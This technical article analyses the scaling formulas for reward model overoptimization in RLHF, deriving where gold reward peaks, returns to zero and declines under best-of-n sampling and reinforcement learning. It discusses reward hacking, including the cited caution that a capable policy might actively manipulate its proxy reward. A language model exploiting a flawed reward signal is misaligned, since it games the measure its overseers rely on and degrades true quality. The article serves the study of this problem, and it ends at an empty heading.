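# Peaks, zero crossings and tails of the square-root-KL curves for gold reward

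## The two formulas and the measurements behind them

Reward model overoptimization occurs when a language model gets worse because it has been optimized too hard against an imperfect measure of quality. It usually arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Developers show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, to predict people's choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. At first the responses improve as the scores rise, but past some point they get worse while the scores keep rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

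Researchers had often seen this rise and fall but had seldom measured it carefully, because each point on the curve needs many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. It found that two short formulas, each with two adjustable numbers, fit the curves well.

The proxy reward is the score from the imperfect reward model, which is the score the optimizer optimizes. The gold reward is the score that stands for true quality, measured as the gain over its value before optimization, so it starts at zero. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and the initial policy is the model before optimization.

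The two optimization methods considered here are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the procedure counts as a new policy because its output has a different distribution. RL changes the weights. The 2022 experiment does this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates, each meant to raise the average proxy reward.

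### How far a policy has moved

Both formulas measure the amount of optimization on a common scale, which Gao and colleagues derived from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K for short. Each response has a log ratio, the natural logarithm of its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. K is the average of this log ratio over the optimized policy's responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the optimized policy redraws from the initial policy until it gets a response in the top 1% by some score, every response it can return is 100 times as likely as before, so K = log 100, about 4.6 nats.

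Best-of-n resembles this, with a softer cut. Give each response its proxy quantile u, the share of the initial policy's responses that score below it. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the best-of-n policy gives

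K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Keeping only the top 1/n of responses would give a KL divergence K of log n nats. Best-of-n has a K almost one nat lower because it sometimes returns a response from below the top 1/n. The last column below shows d, the square root of K, which is on the horizontal axis when either formula is plotted.

| n | K (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
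| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 multiplies the cost by sixty and moves d by about 0.7.

Gao and colleagues followed common practice and computed K for best-of-n from this formula instead of measuring it. The derivation assumes that the n draws almost never include the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on K. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, for which the true K can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For answers of a paragraph or more, δ is probably small enough for the formula to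 be accurate. For a prompt with an obvious two-word answer, δ may be too large, and the formula would then overstate how far best-of-n is from the initial policy.

### Why the square root

The choice of d over K comes from an observation at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) plotted the reward model's score during RL training against the square root of K and got a nearly straight line. They explain that for a small change in the policy, K is quadratic in the size of the change and reward is linear in it, so reward should be linear in the square root of K.

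They give this in words; in symbols it runs as follows. Let the new policy assign to each response y the initial probability times 1 + εh(y), where ε is small and h averages to zero under the initial policy (it has to, or the probabilities would no longer sum to one). The average reward changes by ε times the average of h·r, with r the reward of each response. In K the term of order ε cancels, because h averages to zero, and what remains is ½ε² times the average of h². Eliminating ε gives

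gain ≈ ρσ√(2K),

where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the initial policy and ρ is the correlation between h and the reward.

Suppose there are two responses, one worth 1 and one worth 0, each with probability 0.5. Raising the probability of the better response to 0.55 increases the expected reward by 0.05 and gives K = 0.0050. Raising it to 0.60 increases the expected reward by 0.10 and gives K = 0.0201. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the K, or about twice the d.

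The argument assumes that the initial policy is not already at a maximum of the reward. Bai and colleagues thought this reasonable, since nobody had yet optimized the policy for that reward. The argument also applies only to small changes in the policy, and K = 10 does not look small, because the optimized policy's responses are then about 22,000 times as likely, in geometric mean, as they were under the initial policy. Bai and colleagues took the persistence of the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF training stays in the small-change regime anyway. That may be less odd than it sounds, because ten nats spread over a response of 200 tokens (word fragments) come to only 0.05 nats per token.

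*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the square root without assuming small changes. The paper models the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that no policy at divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K). The local argument gives the same coefficient when the correlation is perfect.

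Using d is also convenient because it grows roughly in proportion to the length of an RL run when there is no penalty on K. In such runs, Gao and colleagues saw K grow roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The two arguments explain why a plot against d should start out roughly straight, but they don't determine how it bends or imply that gold reward declines.

### The 2022 experiment

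Gao and colleagues used the environment from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on instruction following, where prompts are instructions in ordinary language. They fine-tuned pretrained GPT-3 models on human demonstrations to get the initial policies. The main runs use a policy with 1.2 billion parameters (1.2B).

The gold reward came from InstructGPT's 6B reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team set aside a tenth of these pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, dropping two smaller ones that barely beat chance. The proxies' training labels therefore had no noise, unlike human labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replicated the work with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They put typical agreement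 between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and flipped a quarter of their labels in some runs to imitate this disagreement.

Many RLHF systems subtract a penalty proportional to K from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero in all but one group of runs, in which they varied it. In that group, gold reward depended only on the K a run reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that the result could be sensitive to training settings.

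The best-of-n results all come from one large pool of N responses per prompt, sorted by proxy reward, rather than from a separate experiment at each n. The response in place i, counting from the bottom, has the highest proxy reward in a known share of the subsets of size n. Weighting the gold scores by those shares gives an efficient, unbiased estimate of the expected gold score at every n. Neighbouring points on a best-of-n curve therefore share most of their data, so part of the curve's smoothness comes from the method.

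After the runs, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's mean score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the initial policy's mean.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look very different. The paper gives one example, with a proxy of 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winning answer is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 the winner is a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it is a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

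The gold-model setup leaves out any gap between what labellers mark and what they want. In the conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A peak against human judgement would then, if anything, come at a lower KL than the peak in these curves.

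### The two forms

For best-of-n, the fitted formula is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

with R the gold reward and log the natural logarithm. These are the best-of-n form and the RL form.

Dividing each formula by d gives the gold reward per unit of distance. In the best-of-n form, this ratio starts at α and falls by β with every unit of d. In the RL form, it equals α at d = 1 and falls by β·log 2, about 0.69β, with every doubling of d. α and β therefore stand for different quantities in the two forms, and comparing a best-of-n β with an RL β is meaningless.

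Gao and colleagues write that they chose both formulas "through experimentation" with all their curves for different proxy sizes and amounts of data, rather than deriving them from theory. The other forms they tried for RL fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient. The evidence for the best-of-n form is somewhat stronger, because they settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards tested it up to n = 60,000. In a forum post also titled *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, leogao wrote that the team suspected deeper theoretical reasons behind the forms.

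*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied the RL form to methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. There was no gold model, so the paper used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. The RL form had half the error of a quadratic in K. This is decent evidence that its shape is about right where there are data, but the comparison did not include the best-of-n form, which is quadratic in d.

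Fitting either formula gives two numbers, which determine the distance at which gold reward peaks, its height there, the distance at which it returns to zero, and how fast it falls beyond that. These features can be calculated even if no measurements were taken near those distances. For each feature, a reader therefore needs to know whether it was observed in the data or extrapolated from the formula, and the first thing to check is how far out the data go.

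### How far the measurements reach

For best-of-n, the range of the measurements is known exactly. The data used to choose the formula end at d = 2.4, and the later test ends at d = 3.2. Aouad and colleagues, using a 70B gold model, went up to n = 8,192, or d = 2.8.

The estimate for RL is much rougher, because Gao and colleagues plot these runs as curves but don't give the range of K or the positions of the peaks as numbers in the text. In *Lecture 9*, Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, describes the plots and puts the K of the RL runs at about ten times that of best-of-n. Ten times best-of-n's 10 nats would be around 100 nats, or a d of about 10, which best-of-n would need some 10⁴⁴ samples to reach.

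Bai and colleagues report that K typically stayed below 100 in their RL runs. Most PPO runs by Coste and colleagues stayed below 150, but they estimated K as half the average squared log-ratio. That estimate agrees with K only while the two policies are close, so their 150 is not quite the same quantity. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that in earlier settings, such as summarization, decline began at around 10 nats of RL.

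Within these ranges, gold reward rises and then falls under both RL and best-of-n, according to the caption to the main plots in the 2022 paper. Lambert writes that under RL, gold reward falls much more sharply with small proxies, and peaks later and declines more gently with larger ones. Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2B and a 6B policy optimized against the same small proxy and found that both gold curves peak at almost the same K. They do not report, in the text or captions, that any curve fell back to zero, the level of the initial policy, or below it.

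Best-of-n sampling may not reach even the peak. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs for 1,000 prompts. With noise-free labels, they found overoptimization difficult to observe, so they used the runs with a quarter of the labels flipped to make it visible.

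## The best-of-n curve: peak, zero crossing and rate of fall

The best-of-n form, R(d) = d(α − βd), is a parabola, so its peak and zero crossing follow from simple algebra. Gao and colleagues give one of these expressions in a figure caption, and I derive the others below from their formula. They show their fitted coefficients only as points on plots, so the worked example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic. An α of 1 is not too large, because by the small-change argument the initial slope is at most √2, about 1.41, when gold scores are scaled to unit variance.

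### Peak and zero crossing

Suppose for now that α and β are both positive. Multiplying out gives R(d) = αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd. The slope starts at α, falls steadily, and reaches zero at

d* = α/(2β).

The curve rises before this point and falls after it, so d* is the peak distance. Putting d* back into the formula gives the peak height:

R* = α²/(2β) − α²/(4β) = α²/(4β).

For gold reward to be zero at some d above zero, the bracket α − βd has to be zero, so the zero crossing is at

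d0 = α/β,

exactly twice the peak distance. In the example, the peak is at d = 2 with height 1, and the zero crossing is at d = 4. This policy gains one standard deviation of gold score at best and has lost all of it by twice the distance.

The same formula can also be written as

R(d) = R* − β(d − d*)².

As a fraction of the peak height, the shortfall from the peak is therefore (d/d* − 1)², which is the same at equal distances on either side of d*. At half of d*, the curve has three quarters of the peak gain. The curve is also quite flat near the top, so any d within 22% of d* gives a gold reward within 5% of the maximum. In the example, this range covers every n from 29 to about 1,080.

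By Gao and colleagues' formula, the maximum gold score is α²/(4β), reached at a distance of α/(2β). However, their caption for a plot of "Max BoN gold scores" gives α/(2β), in both the original paper and the conference version. That expression can't be a score, because α is gold reward per unit of d and β is gold reward per unit of d squared, so α/(2β) is in units of d. The two quantities differ by a factor of α/2 and agree only when α = 2. In the example, the caption's expression gives 2, but the true height is 1. It is unclear from the caption which of the two the plot shows, so it is safer to calculate the peak height from α and β.

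### The same features in nats and in samples

Since K = d², squaring the two distances gives

K* = α²/(4β²) and K0 = α²/β² = 4K*.

The zero crossing comes at four times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the coefficients (the RL form has a different fixed ratio). In the example, the peak is at 4 nats and the crossing is at 16.

Samples are what a user of best-of-n actually pays for, and there the gap is much wider. Once n is more than a few dozen, K is close to log n − 1, so log n is about K + 1. At the zero crossing this gives

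log n0 ≈ 4K* + 1 ≈ 4(log n* − 1) + 1 = 4 log n* − 3,

where n* and n0 are the numbers of samples at the peak and at the crossing. Taking exponentials,

n0 ≈ n*⁴/e³,

with e³ about 20. For the example, the approximation gives 23.5 million and the exact conversion 24.2 million. It is worse for very early peaks. For a peak at n = 10 it gives about 500, when the exact answer is about 740.

The table follows the example curve from two samples to a billion.

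| n | K (nats) | d | Gold reward (α = 1, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 12.82 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 billion | 19.72 | 4.44 | −0.49 |

An experiment up to n = 60,000, the largest n in the 2022 paper, would clearly show this peak and the loss of a third of the gain after it. The zero crossing would be impractical to measure, because it would take 400 times as many samples, or 24 million per prompt. At the speed of the best-of-n runs by Coste and colleagues, generating that many responses to each of 1,000 prompts would take about 1.35 million GPU hours, or 150 years on one GPU, and the selected responses would be no better on average than the first one drawn. If the peak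 were at n = 1,000, the crossing would be at about 50 billion samples.

The crossing is also very sensitive to the fit. In the example, raising α/β by 10% moves the peak from n = 147 to n = 343, which is tolerable for most purposes, but it moves the crossing from n = 24 million to about 700 million.

The zero crossing falls within 60,000 samples only if the peak comes by about n = 32. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak well before that, for a reward model given only the answers to maths problems, without the questions. The selected answer was correct most often at n = 4, and six percentage points less often at n = 256. Under the best-of-n form, a curve with that peak would cross zero at about n = 34. The data don't test that number directly, but they make a crossing within the measured range likely, because the top 1% of answers by score were correct about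 three percentage points less often than answers in general. At n = 256, more than nine in ten selections come from that top 1%.

These conversions use a formula for K that can overstate the true divergence, as Beirami and colleagues proved. This doesn't affect predictions in samples if the fit used the same formula for its horizontal axis, as the fits by Gao and colleagues did, because converting back to n undoes the error exactly. Predictions in nats are less reliable. Suppose that, for some prompt, the initial policy gives the response that the proxy scores highest one time in a million. As n grows, best-of-n ends up returning that response every time, and the true K settles at log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The true K for that prompt can therefore never reach a crossing at 16 nats, even though one could in principle draw the 24 million samples that correspond to 16 nats under the formula.

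### When the curve has no peak

The expressions for d* and R* describe a peak at a distance above zero only if α and β are both positive. A fitting routine can return a negative value for either coefficient, and the expressions will still produce numbers.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can respond to stronger selection, one for each sign combination of the best-of-n form.

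| α | β | Gold reward as d grows | Name in Khalaf and colleagues | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | rises to a peak, then falls | reward hacking | positive | positive |
| positive | negative | rises ever faster | monotonic improvement | negative | negative |
| negative | positive | falls from the start | immediate decline | negative | positive |
| negative | negative | falls to a low point, then rises | reward grokking | positive | negative |

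A positive α/(2β) may therefore be the distance to a low point. A curve with a positive α²/(4β) may fall from the start, in which case the best choice is n = 1, meaning no selection. If β is zero, the curve is a straight line with no turning point. If α is zero and β is positive, the curve starts level and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues call the peak in the first row the hacking threshold and treat it as the ideal setting for a selection method.

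A fit does not belong in the second row just because the data show no decline. Coste and colleagues also tried selecting with ensembles of five reward models, scoring each response by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method showed any overoptimization up to n = 12,500, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. At that n, d is 2.90, so a curve of the best-of-n form is still rising if α/(2β) is greater than 2.90, or equivalently if β is less than about 0.17α. A small positive β would satisfy this and put the peak beyond the data. Gui and colleagues prove, without assuming this formula, that no finite pool of responses can establish that gold reward keeps rising at values of n larger than the pool.

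### How fast gold reward falls

Past the peak, the slope in d is negative and keeps getting steeper. At the zero crossing it is α − 2β(α/β) = −α, so the curve falls through zero as steeply as it rose from the origin. Each further unit of d takes more divergence than the last, with 3 nats needed to go from d = 1 to d = 2 and 9 nats to go from d = 4 to d = 5.

To get the loss per nat, write the curve in terms of K:

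R = α√K − βK.

Its slope is α/(2√K) − β. Since α/2 equals βd*, the loss in gold reward from one extra nat is

β(1 − d*/d).

The loss per nat is zero at the peak and β/2 at the zero crossing, where d is twice d*. Farther out, it approaches β without reaching it. In the example, the loss per nat is 0.09 at n = 60,000 and 0.125 at the crossing, with a limit of 0.25.

Gold reward declines slowly as n grows. Once n is large, multiplying it by ten adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence, so a tenfold increase in samples can never lower the reward by more than about 2.3β. In the example that limit is 0.58, and going from 24 million to 240 million samples lowers the reward by 0.30. The loss from one extra sample is the loss per nat divided by n, which at n = 60,000 in the example is about 1.5 millionths of a standard deviation. Plotted against n on an ordinary scale, the curve would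 look almost level after its peak, while plotted against d it bends downward more and more steeply.

When n is very large, the βK term dominates and K is close to log n, so the curve falls roughly as −β log n. This limit is correct but very misleading as an estimate, because the exact expression is −βK(1 − d0/d) and the correction d0/d shrinks slowly. At a billion samples in the example, −β log n is −5.2, while the curve is at −0.49. The correction falls to 0.1 only when d is ten times d0, which in the example means a K of 1,600 nats and a number of samples with almost 700 digits.

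The coefficient β is still useful as a measure of how badly the proxy fails under optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy on responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn to favour longer answers from data in which longer answers tended to be better, and keep favouring them after extra length stopped helping. They add that the β term brings an unbounded loss of utility in the limit. This is true of the formula, but if gold reward is bounded, the expected gold reward of actual best-of-n sampling cannot fall without limit, because it is a weighted average over the initial policy's responses.

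## The reinforcement learning curve: peak, zero crossing and rate of fall

The RL form, R(d) = d(α − β log d), has log d where the best-of-n form has d, so the curve falls from its peak more slowly than a parabola. Gao and colleagues give no expressions for its peak or zero crossing, but both follow from basic calculus. The worked example uses invented coefficients, α = 0.783 and β = 0.3, which put the peak at d = 5 with a height of 1.5.

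### Peak and zero crossing

Take β to be positive. The slope of the curve is

α − β − β log d,

which falls steadily as d grows and reaches zero where log d = α/β − 1. The peak distance is therefore

d* = e^(α/β − 1).

At that distance the bracket α − β log d equals β, so the peak height is

R* = βd*.

The bracket itself reaches zero where log d = α/β, which gives the zero crossing:

d0 = e^(α/β) = e·d*.

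The zero crossing is always at e (about 2.72) times the distance of the peak and e² (about 7.4) times its KL divergence. For the best-of-n form, these ratios are 2 and 4. In the example, gold reward peaks at K = 25 nats and returns to zero at K = 185 nats (d = 13.6).

On the plot, α is the gold reward at d = 1, and β is the peak height divided by the peak distance. The peak's distance d* and height R* are enough to calculate both coefficients, with β = R*/d* and α = β(1 + log d*). The example's coefficients came from this calculation.

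These expressions are correct only for the natural logarithm. Gao and colleagues do not name the base, but in an appendix they write log x as the limit of n(x^(1/n) − 1), which is true only of the natural logarithm. A fit with base-10 logarithms gives a β 2.3 times as large. Putting that β into e^(α/β) would place the example's zero crossing at d = 3.1 instead of 13.6.

With x for d/d*, the formula becomes

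R = R*·x(1 − log x),

so every RL curve with a positive β has the same shape, stretched to its own peak distance and height. At half the peak distance the curve has 85% of its maximum, and at twice the peak distance it still has 61%, where the best-of-n form has already lost everything. The top is also broader. Gold reward stays within 5% of the maximum from 0.70 to 1.33 times d*, which in the example means any K between 12 and 44 nats. Stopping a run somewhat early or late therefore costs little, but the same flatness makes the exact peak hard to locate from noisy scores.

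### Sensitivity to α/β

The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β. Raising the ratio by 0.1 multiplies d* by e^0.1, an increase of about 11%, and K* by e^0.2, an increase of about 22%. The zero crossing grows by the same factors.

An error of 0.1 in α/β is small when the ratio is 2.61. A 10% error is 0.26, which would move the example's peak from 25 nats to 42. In the best-of-n form, the same percentage error moves K* by only 21%. The RL form is also more sensitive to percentage errors when the peak comes later, because α/β equals 1 + log d* and is therefore larger, so the same percentage produces a larger error in the exponent. For a peak at 100 nats, a 10% error nearly doubles K*.

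The next table keeps α at 0.783 and changes only β.

| β | α/β | K at the peak | Peak height | K at the zero crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.24 | 12 | 1.21 | 88 |
| 0.30 | 2.61 | 25 | 1.50 | 185 |
| 0.25 | 3.13 | 71 | 2.11 | 525 |
| 0.20 | 3.92 | 340 | 3.69 | 2,515 |

Cutting β from 0.30 to 0.20 moves the peak from 25 nats to 340. A modest fall in β, of the kind Gao and colleagues saw as proxies grew, can therefore move the peak out of the measured range. At β = 0.10 the peak would be at about 856,000 nats, so in practice the curve would only rise.

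Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the slope of proxy reward and α as regressional Goodhart, the part of the optimization that goes into selecting noise in the proxy. This has a definite meaning in the best-of-n form, where α is the slope at the origin. In the RL form the slope equals α only at d = 1/e, about 0.37, and that distance has no special significance, so α can't simply be read as the strength of the useful signal, or β as the damage. Measuring K in bits instead of nats would leave the curve as it is but add 0.18 to α/β, because d = 1 would refer to a different distance. The peak and the zero crossing don't depend on the unit, so they are safer to compare between runs than α.

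### The fall after the peak

In terms of d, the slope can be written as −β log(d/d*). It is −β at the zero crossing and keeps getting steeper, though only logarithmically. The picture in nats is different. Since d = √K, the curve is

R = √K(α − (β/2) log K),

and the loss in gold reward from one extra nat is

β log(d/d*)/(2d).

The logarithm in the numerator grows more slowly than the d in the denominator, so the loss per nat rises from zero at the peak, reaches a maximum and then shrinks. Setting its derivative to zero gives log(d/d*) = 1, which is the zero crossing exactly. The greatest loss per nat is therefore

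β/(2d0),

or about 0.011 in the example.

As K increases, gold reward falls fastest where it crosses zero, because the second derivative of R with respect to K is −R/(4K²). The curve bends downward while gold reward is positive and upward once it is negative, whatever the values of α and β. The plots by Gao and colleagues do not show this change in curvature because they use the square-root axis d, against which the RL form bends downward everywhere.

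| K (nats) | d | Gold reward (α = 0.783, β = 0.3) | Change from one extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.78 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.15 | +0.069 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.38 | +0.022 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.39 | −0.007 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.92 | −0.010 |
| 185 | 13.6 | 0.00 | −0.011 |
| 400 | 20.0 | −2.31 | −0.010 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | −8.01 | −0.009 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | −59.86 | −0.004 |

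The curve reaches half of its peak gain at K = 1 and falls back to half at K = 116. From 100 to 400 nats, the loss per nat stays within 6% of its maximum, so this stretch would look like a straight line on a linear K axis.

Although the loss per nat shrinks towards zero, the total loss has no limit. When d is very large the β log d term outweighs α, and the curve falls as

−βd log d = −(β/2)√K log K.

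For large d, the RL curve falls as −βd log d. This is faster than √K but slower than K, so as a function of K in nats, the RL curve eventually falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve, which falls as −βK. The RL limit is an even worse estimate of its curve than the best-of-n limit, because the exact expression is −βd log d·(1 − log d0/log d) and the correction, log d0/log d, shrinks slowly. At 10,000 nats in the example, −βd log d is −138 and the curve is at −60. The correction falls to 0.1 only when d equals d0 to the tenth power, at a K of about 5 × 10²² nats.

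No language model producing ordinary responses comes close to that. Suppose a policy always returns the same 200-token response, and the initial policy assigns those tokens, on average, the same probability as random picks from a vocabulary of 50,000. K is then about 2,200 nats. The mathematical tail begins far beyond the distances at which the formula could describe a real run, so only the fall from the peak to somewhat past the zero crossing matters.

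There is little evidence for that stretch of the curve. Gao and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting each curve to its low-K part and extending it to higher K. But they chose the RL form after seeing the RL curves, so success in this test is weaker evidence than an advance prediction would be. They also advise caution in extrapolating, since a more capable policy might actively manipulate the proxy and break the trend. If RL measurements reach about 100 nats, as Lambert's rough description of the plots suggests, they include a zero crossing only when the peak comes before 13.5 nats. The example's crossing would lie well beyond that range. OpenAI's earlier settings, in which decline began at around 10 nats, would be a better place to look, because the predicted crossing is at 74 nats.

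Other data have not settled the ratio of e between the distances of the zero crossing and the peak either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a quadratic in d fitted the win rates about as well as the RL form did. A quadratic that starts from zero is the best-of-n form, which has a ratio of 2. Two formulas can evidently fit the measured range about equally well and still give values of K for the zero crossing that differ by a factor of almost two.

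### From distance to training steps

A person watching a training run usually knows the step count better than K. Without a KL penalty, K grows roughly as the square of the step count, so d is roughly proportional to the step count and the ratios for d also apply to steps. If gold reward peaks at step 1,000, it should fall to 61% of its maximum at step 2,000 and to zero at about step 2,720.

One would expect K to grow quadratically with steps if every update pushed the policy by a similar amount in the same direction. The total change would then be proportional to steps, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that K is quadratic in the size of the total change when that change is small. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, and K would grow only in proportion to steps. PPO helps to keep the updates similar in size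 because its objective implicitly penalizes moving far from a recent version of the policy.

Going from the peak to the crossing therefore takes far less compute in RL than in best-of-n. The RL crossing comes after 2.7 times as many steps as the peak, while best-of-n with a peak at n = 147 would need 24 million samples per prompt to reach its crossing. An experimenter could observe an RL zero crossing by continuing the run, provided it stays stable. This also makes overshooting easier. The loss per nat is greatest at the crossing, but later steps add more nats than earlier ones, so the loss per step keeps increasing. In the example, with the peak at step 1,000, a hundred further steps lower the gold reward by about 0.15 at the crossing and by about 0.25 at twice the crossing distance.

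A KL penalty makes the conversion unreliable. In the runs where Gao and colleagues used larger penalties, K levelled off, and gold reward settled with it. Extra steps then hardly move the policy along the curve, so only K shows its position. But runs with little or no penalty are still common. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight model, recommends adjusting the penalty by domain and notes that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics.

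*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to satisfy written lists of criteria, with a cheap language model as the judge. It used GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Every 20 steps, a stronger model graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark, and this grade served as the gold score. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell 21.5 points by step 600. If d was proportional to steps, step 600 was at three times the peak distance, where x(1 − log x) is −0.30. Under the RL form, the run would then have lost 1.3 times its peak gain and ended below its starting point. The 21.5-point fall would imply a peak gain of about 17 points, from a start of about 51%.

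Two further runs in the same experiment provide a partial check. They began from the same model but ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They also peaked near step 200, at slightly higher scores, yet fell by only 18.0 and 16.4 points. Under the RL form, runs with the same start and peak step fall in proportion to their peak gain, so the runs with higher peaks should have fallen further. Slower growth of K in those two runs could explain the discrepancy. So could true peaks some 20 to 30 steps later than the first run's, a difference that would be hard to detect with grades taken every 20 steps on a nearly flat top. The data are compatible with the formula but give it little support, and the reward was a judge with a checklist instead of a trained reward model.

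### Near the origin

As d approaches zero, R also approaches zero, but the slope α − β − β log d grows without limit, so the RL form starts out vertical. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the form "likely does not hold near the origin", but they still preferred it to the alternatives they tried that had a finite starting slope.

A vertical start contradicts the small-change argument, which gives a finite slope, and is impossible under mild conditions. Aouad and colleagues derived a cap of σ√(2K) for normal rewards. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that this cap holds for losses as well as gains, and for any reward whose tails under the initial policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normal scores with unit variance, gold reward per unit of d therefore can't exceed 1.41. *Theoretical Limits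 of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a case with normal rewards in which the gain equals the cap, and even there the curve is a straight line from the origin with a finite slope.

The ratio R/d in the RL form is α − β log d, which rises above 1.41 when d is small enough, making that part of the curve impossible. In the example this happens below d = 0.12, or K = 0.015 nats, within the first 2.4% of the steps to the peak. A larger part of the curve is doubtful. If the first updates improve the proxy in a direction whose correlation with gold reward is 0.7, the true curve starts with a slope of 0.99, and the formula lies above a line of that slope until d = 0.50, a tenth of the way to the peak. This matters little for a peak at 25 nats, but a great deal for a fit whose peak is at a fraction of a nat.

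Such fits can occur because, when β is positive, the logarithmic term −β log d outweighs any negative α at small enough d. The curve therefore always rises first and peaks above zero. A negative α doesn't make it fall immediately, whereas in the best-of-n form it does. The curve is a straight line only when β is zero, and it then falls throughout if α is negative. When β is negative, the curve falls to a minimum at d* and then rises, crossing zero at d0.

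In theory, gold reward can fall from the start of RL. Immediate decline is one of four patterns listed by Khalaf and colleagues, and the theorem behind them applies both to best-of-n and to the policy that multiplies each response's initial probability by an exponential function of its proxy reward. That policy is the exact solution to RL with a KL penalty. A proxy whose scores were negatively correlated with gold reward from the first update would produce such a decline.

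Suppose fitting the RL form to a run of this kind gives α = −0.1 and β = 0.1. The curve then peaks at d = 0.14, or 0.018 nats, with a height of 0.014, and returns to zero at 0.14 nats. Every checkpoint beyond that has a negative gold reward, and the peak exists only because the formula always has one. Any negative α puts the peak below 0.14 nats, closer to the initial policy than best-of-2. Since α is the fitted gold reward at K = 1, a negative α means the curve is already below the initial policy's level after one nat, and the sensible estimate of the best stopping point is then step zero.

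## What the choice of formula fixes before any data are seen

The distance and height of an RL curve's peak are enough to recover both of its coefficients. The same is true of the best-of-n form, where

α = 2R*/d* and β = R*/d*².

Anyone who knows where the peak is and how high it is can therefore draw the rest of the curve without looking at the data again. With x for d/d*, every best-of-n fit with a peak is

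R/R* = 2x − x²,

the counterpart of the RL form's x(1 − log x). Neither expression contains a coefficient, so once the fit has placed the peak, nothing is left over to adjust how quickly gold reward falls or where it gets back to zero.

### Two curves through one peak

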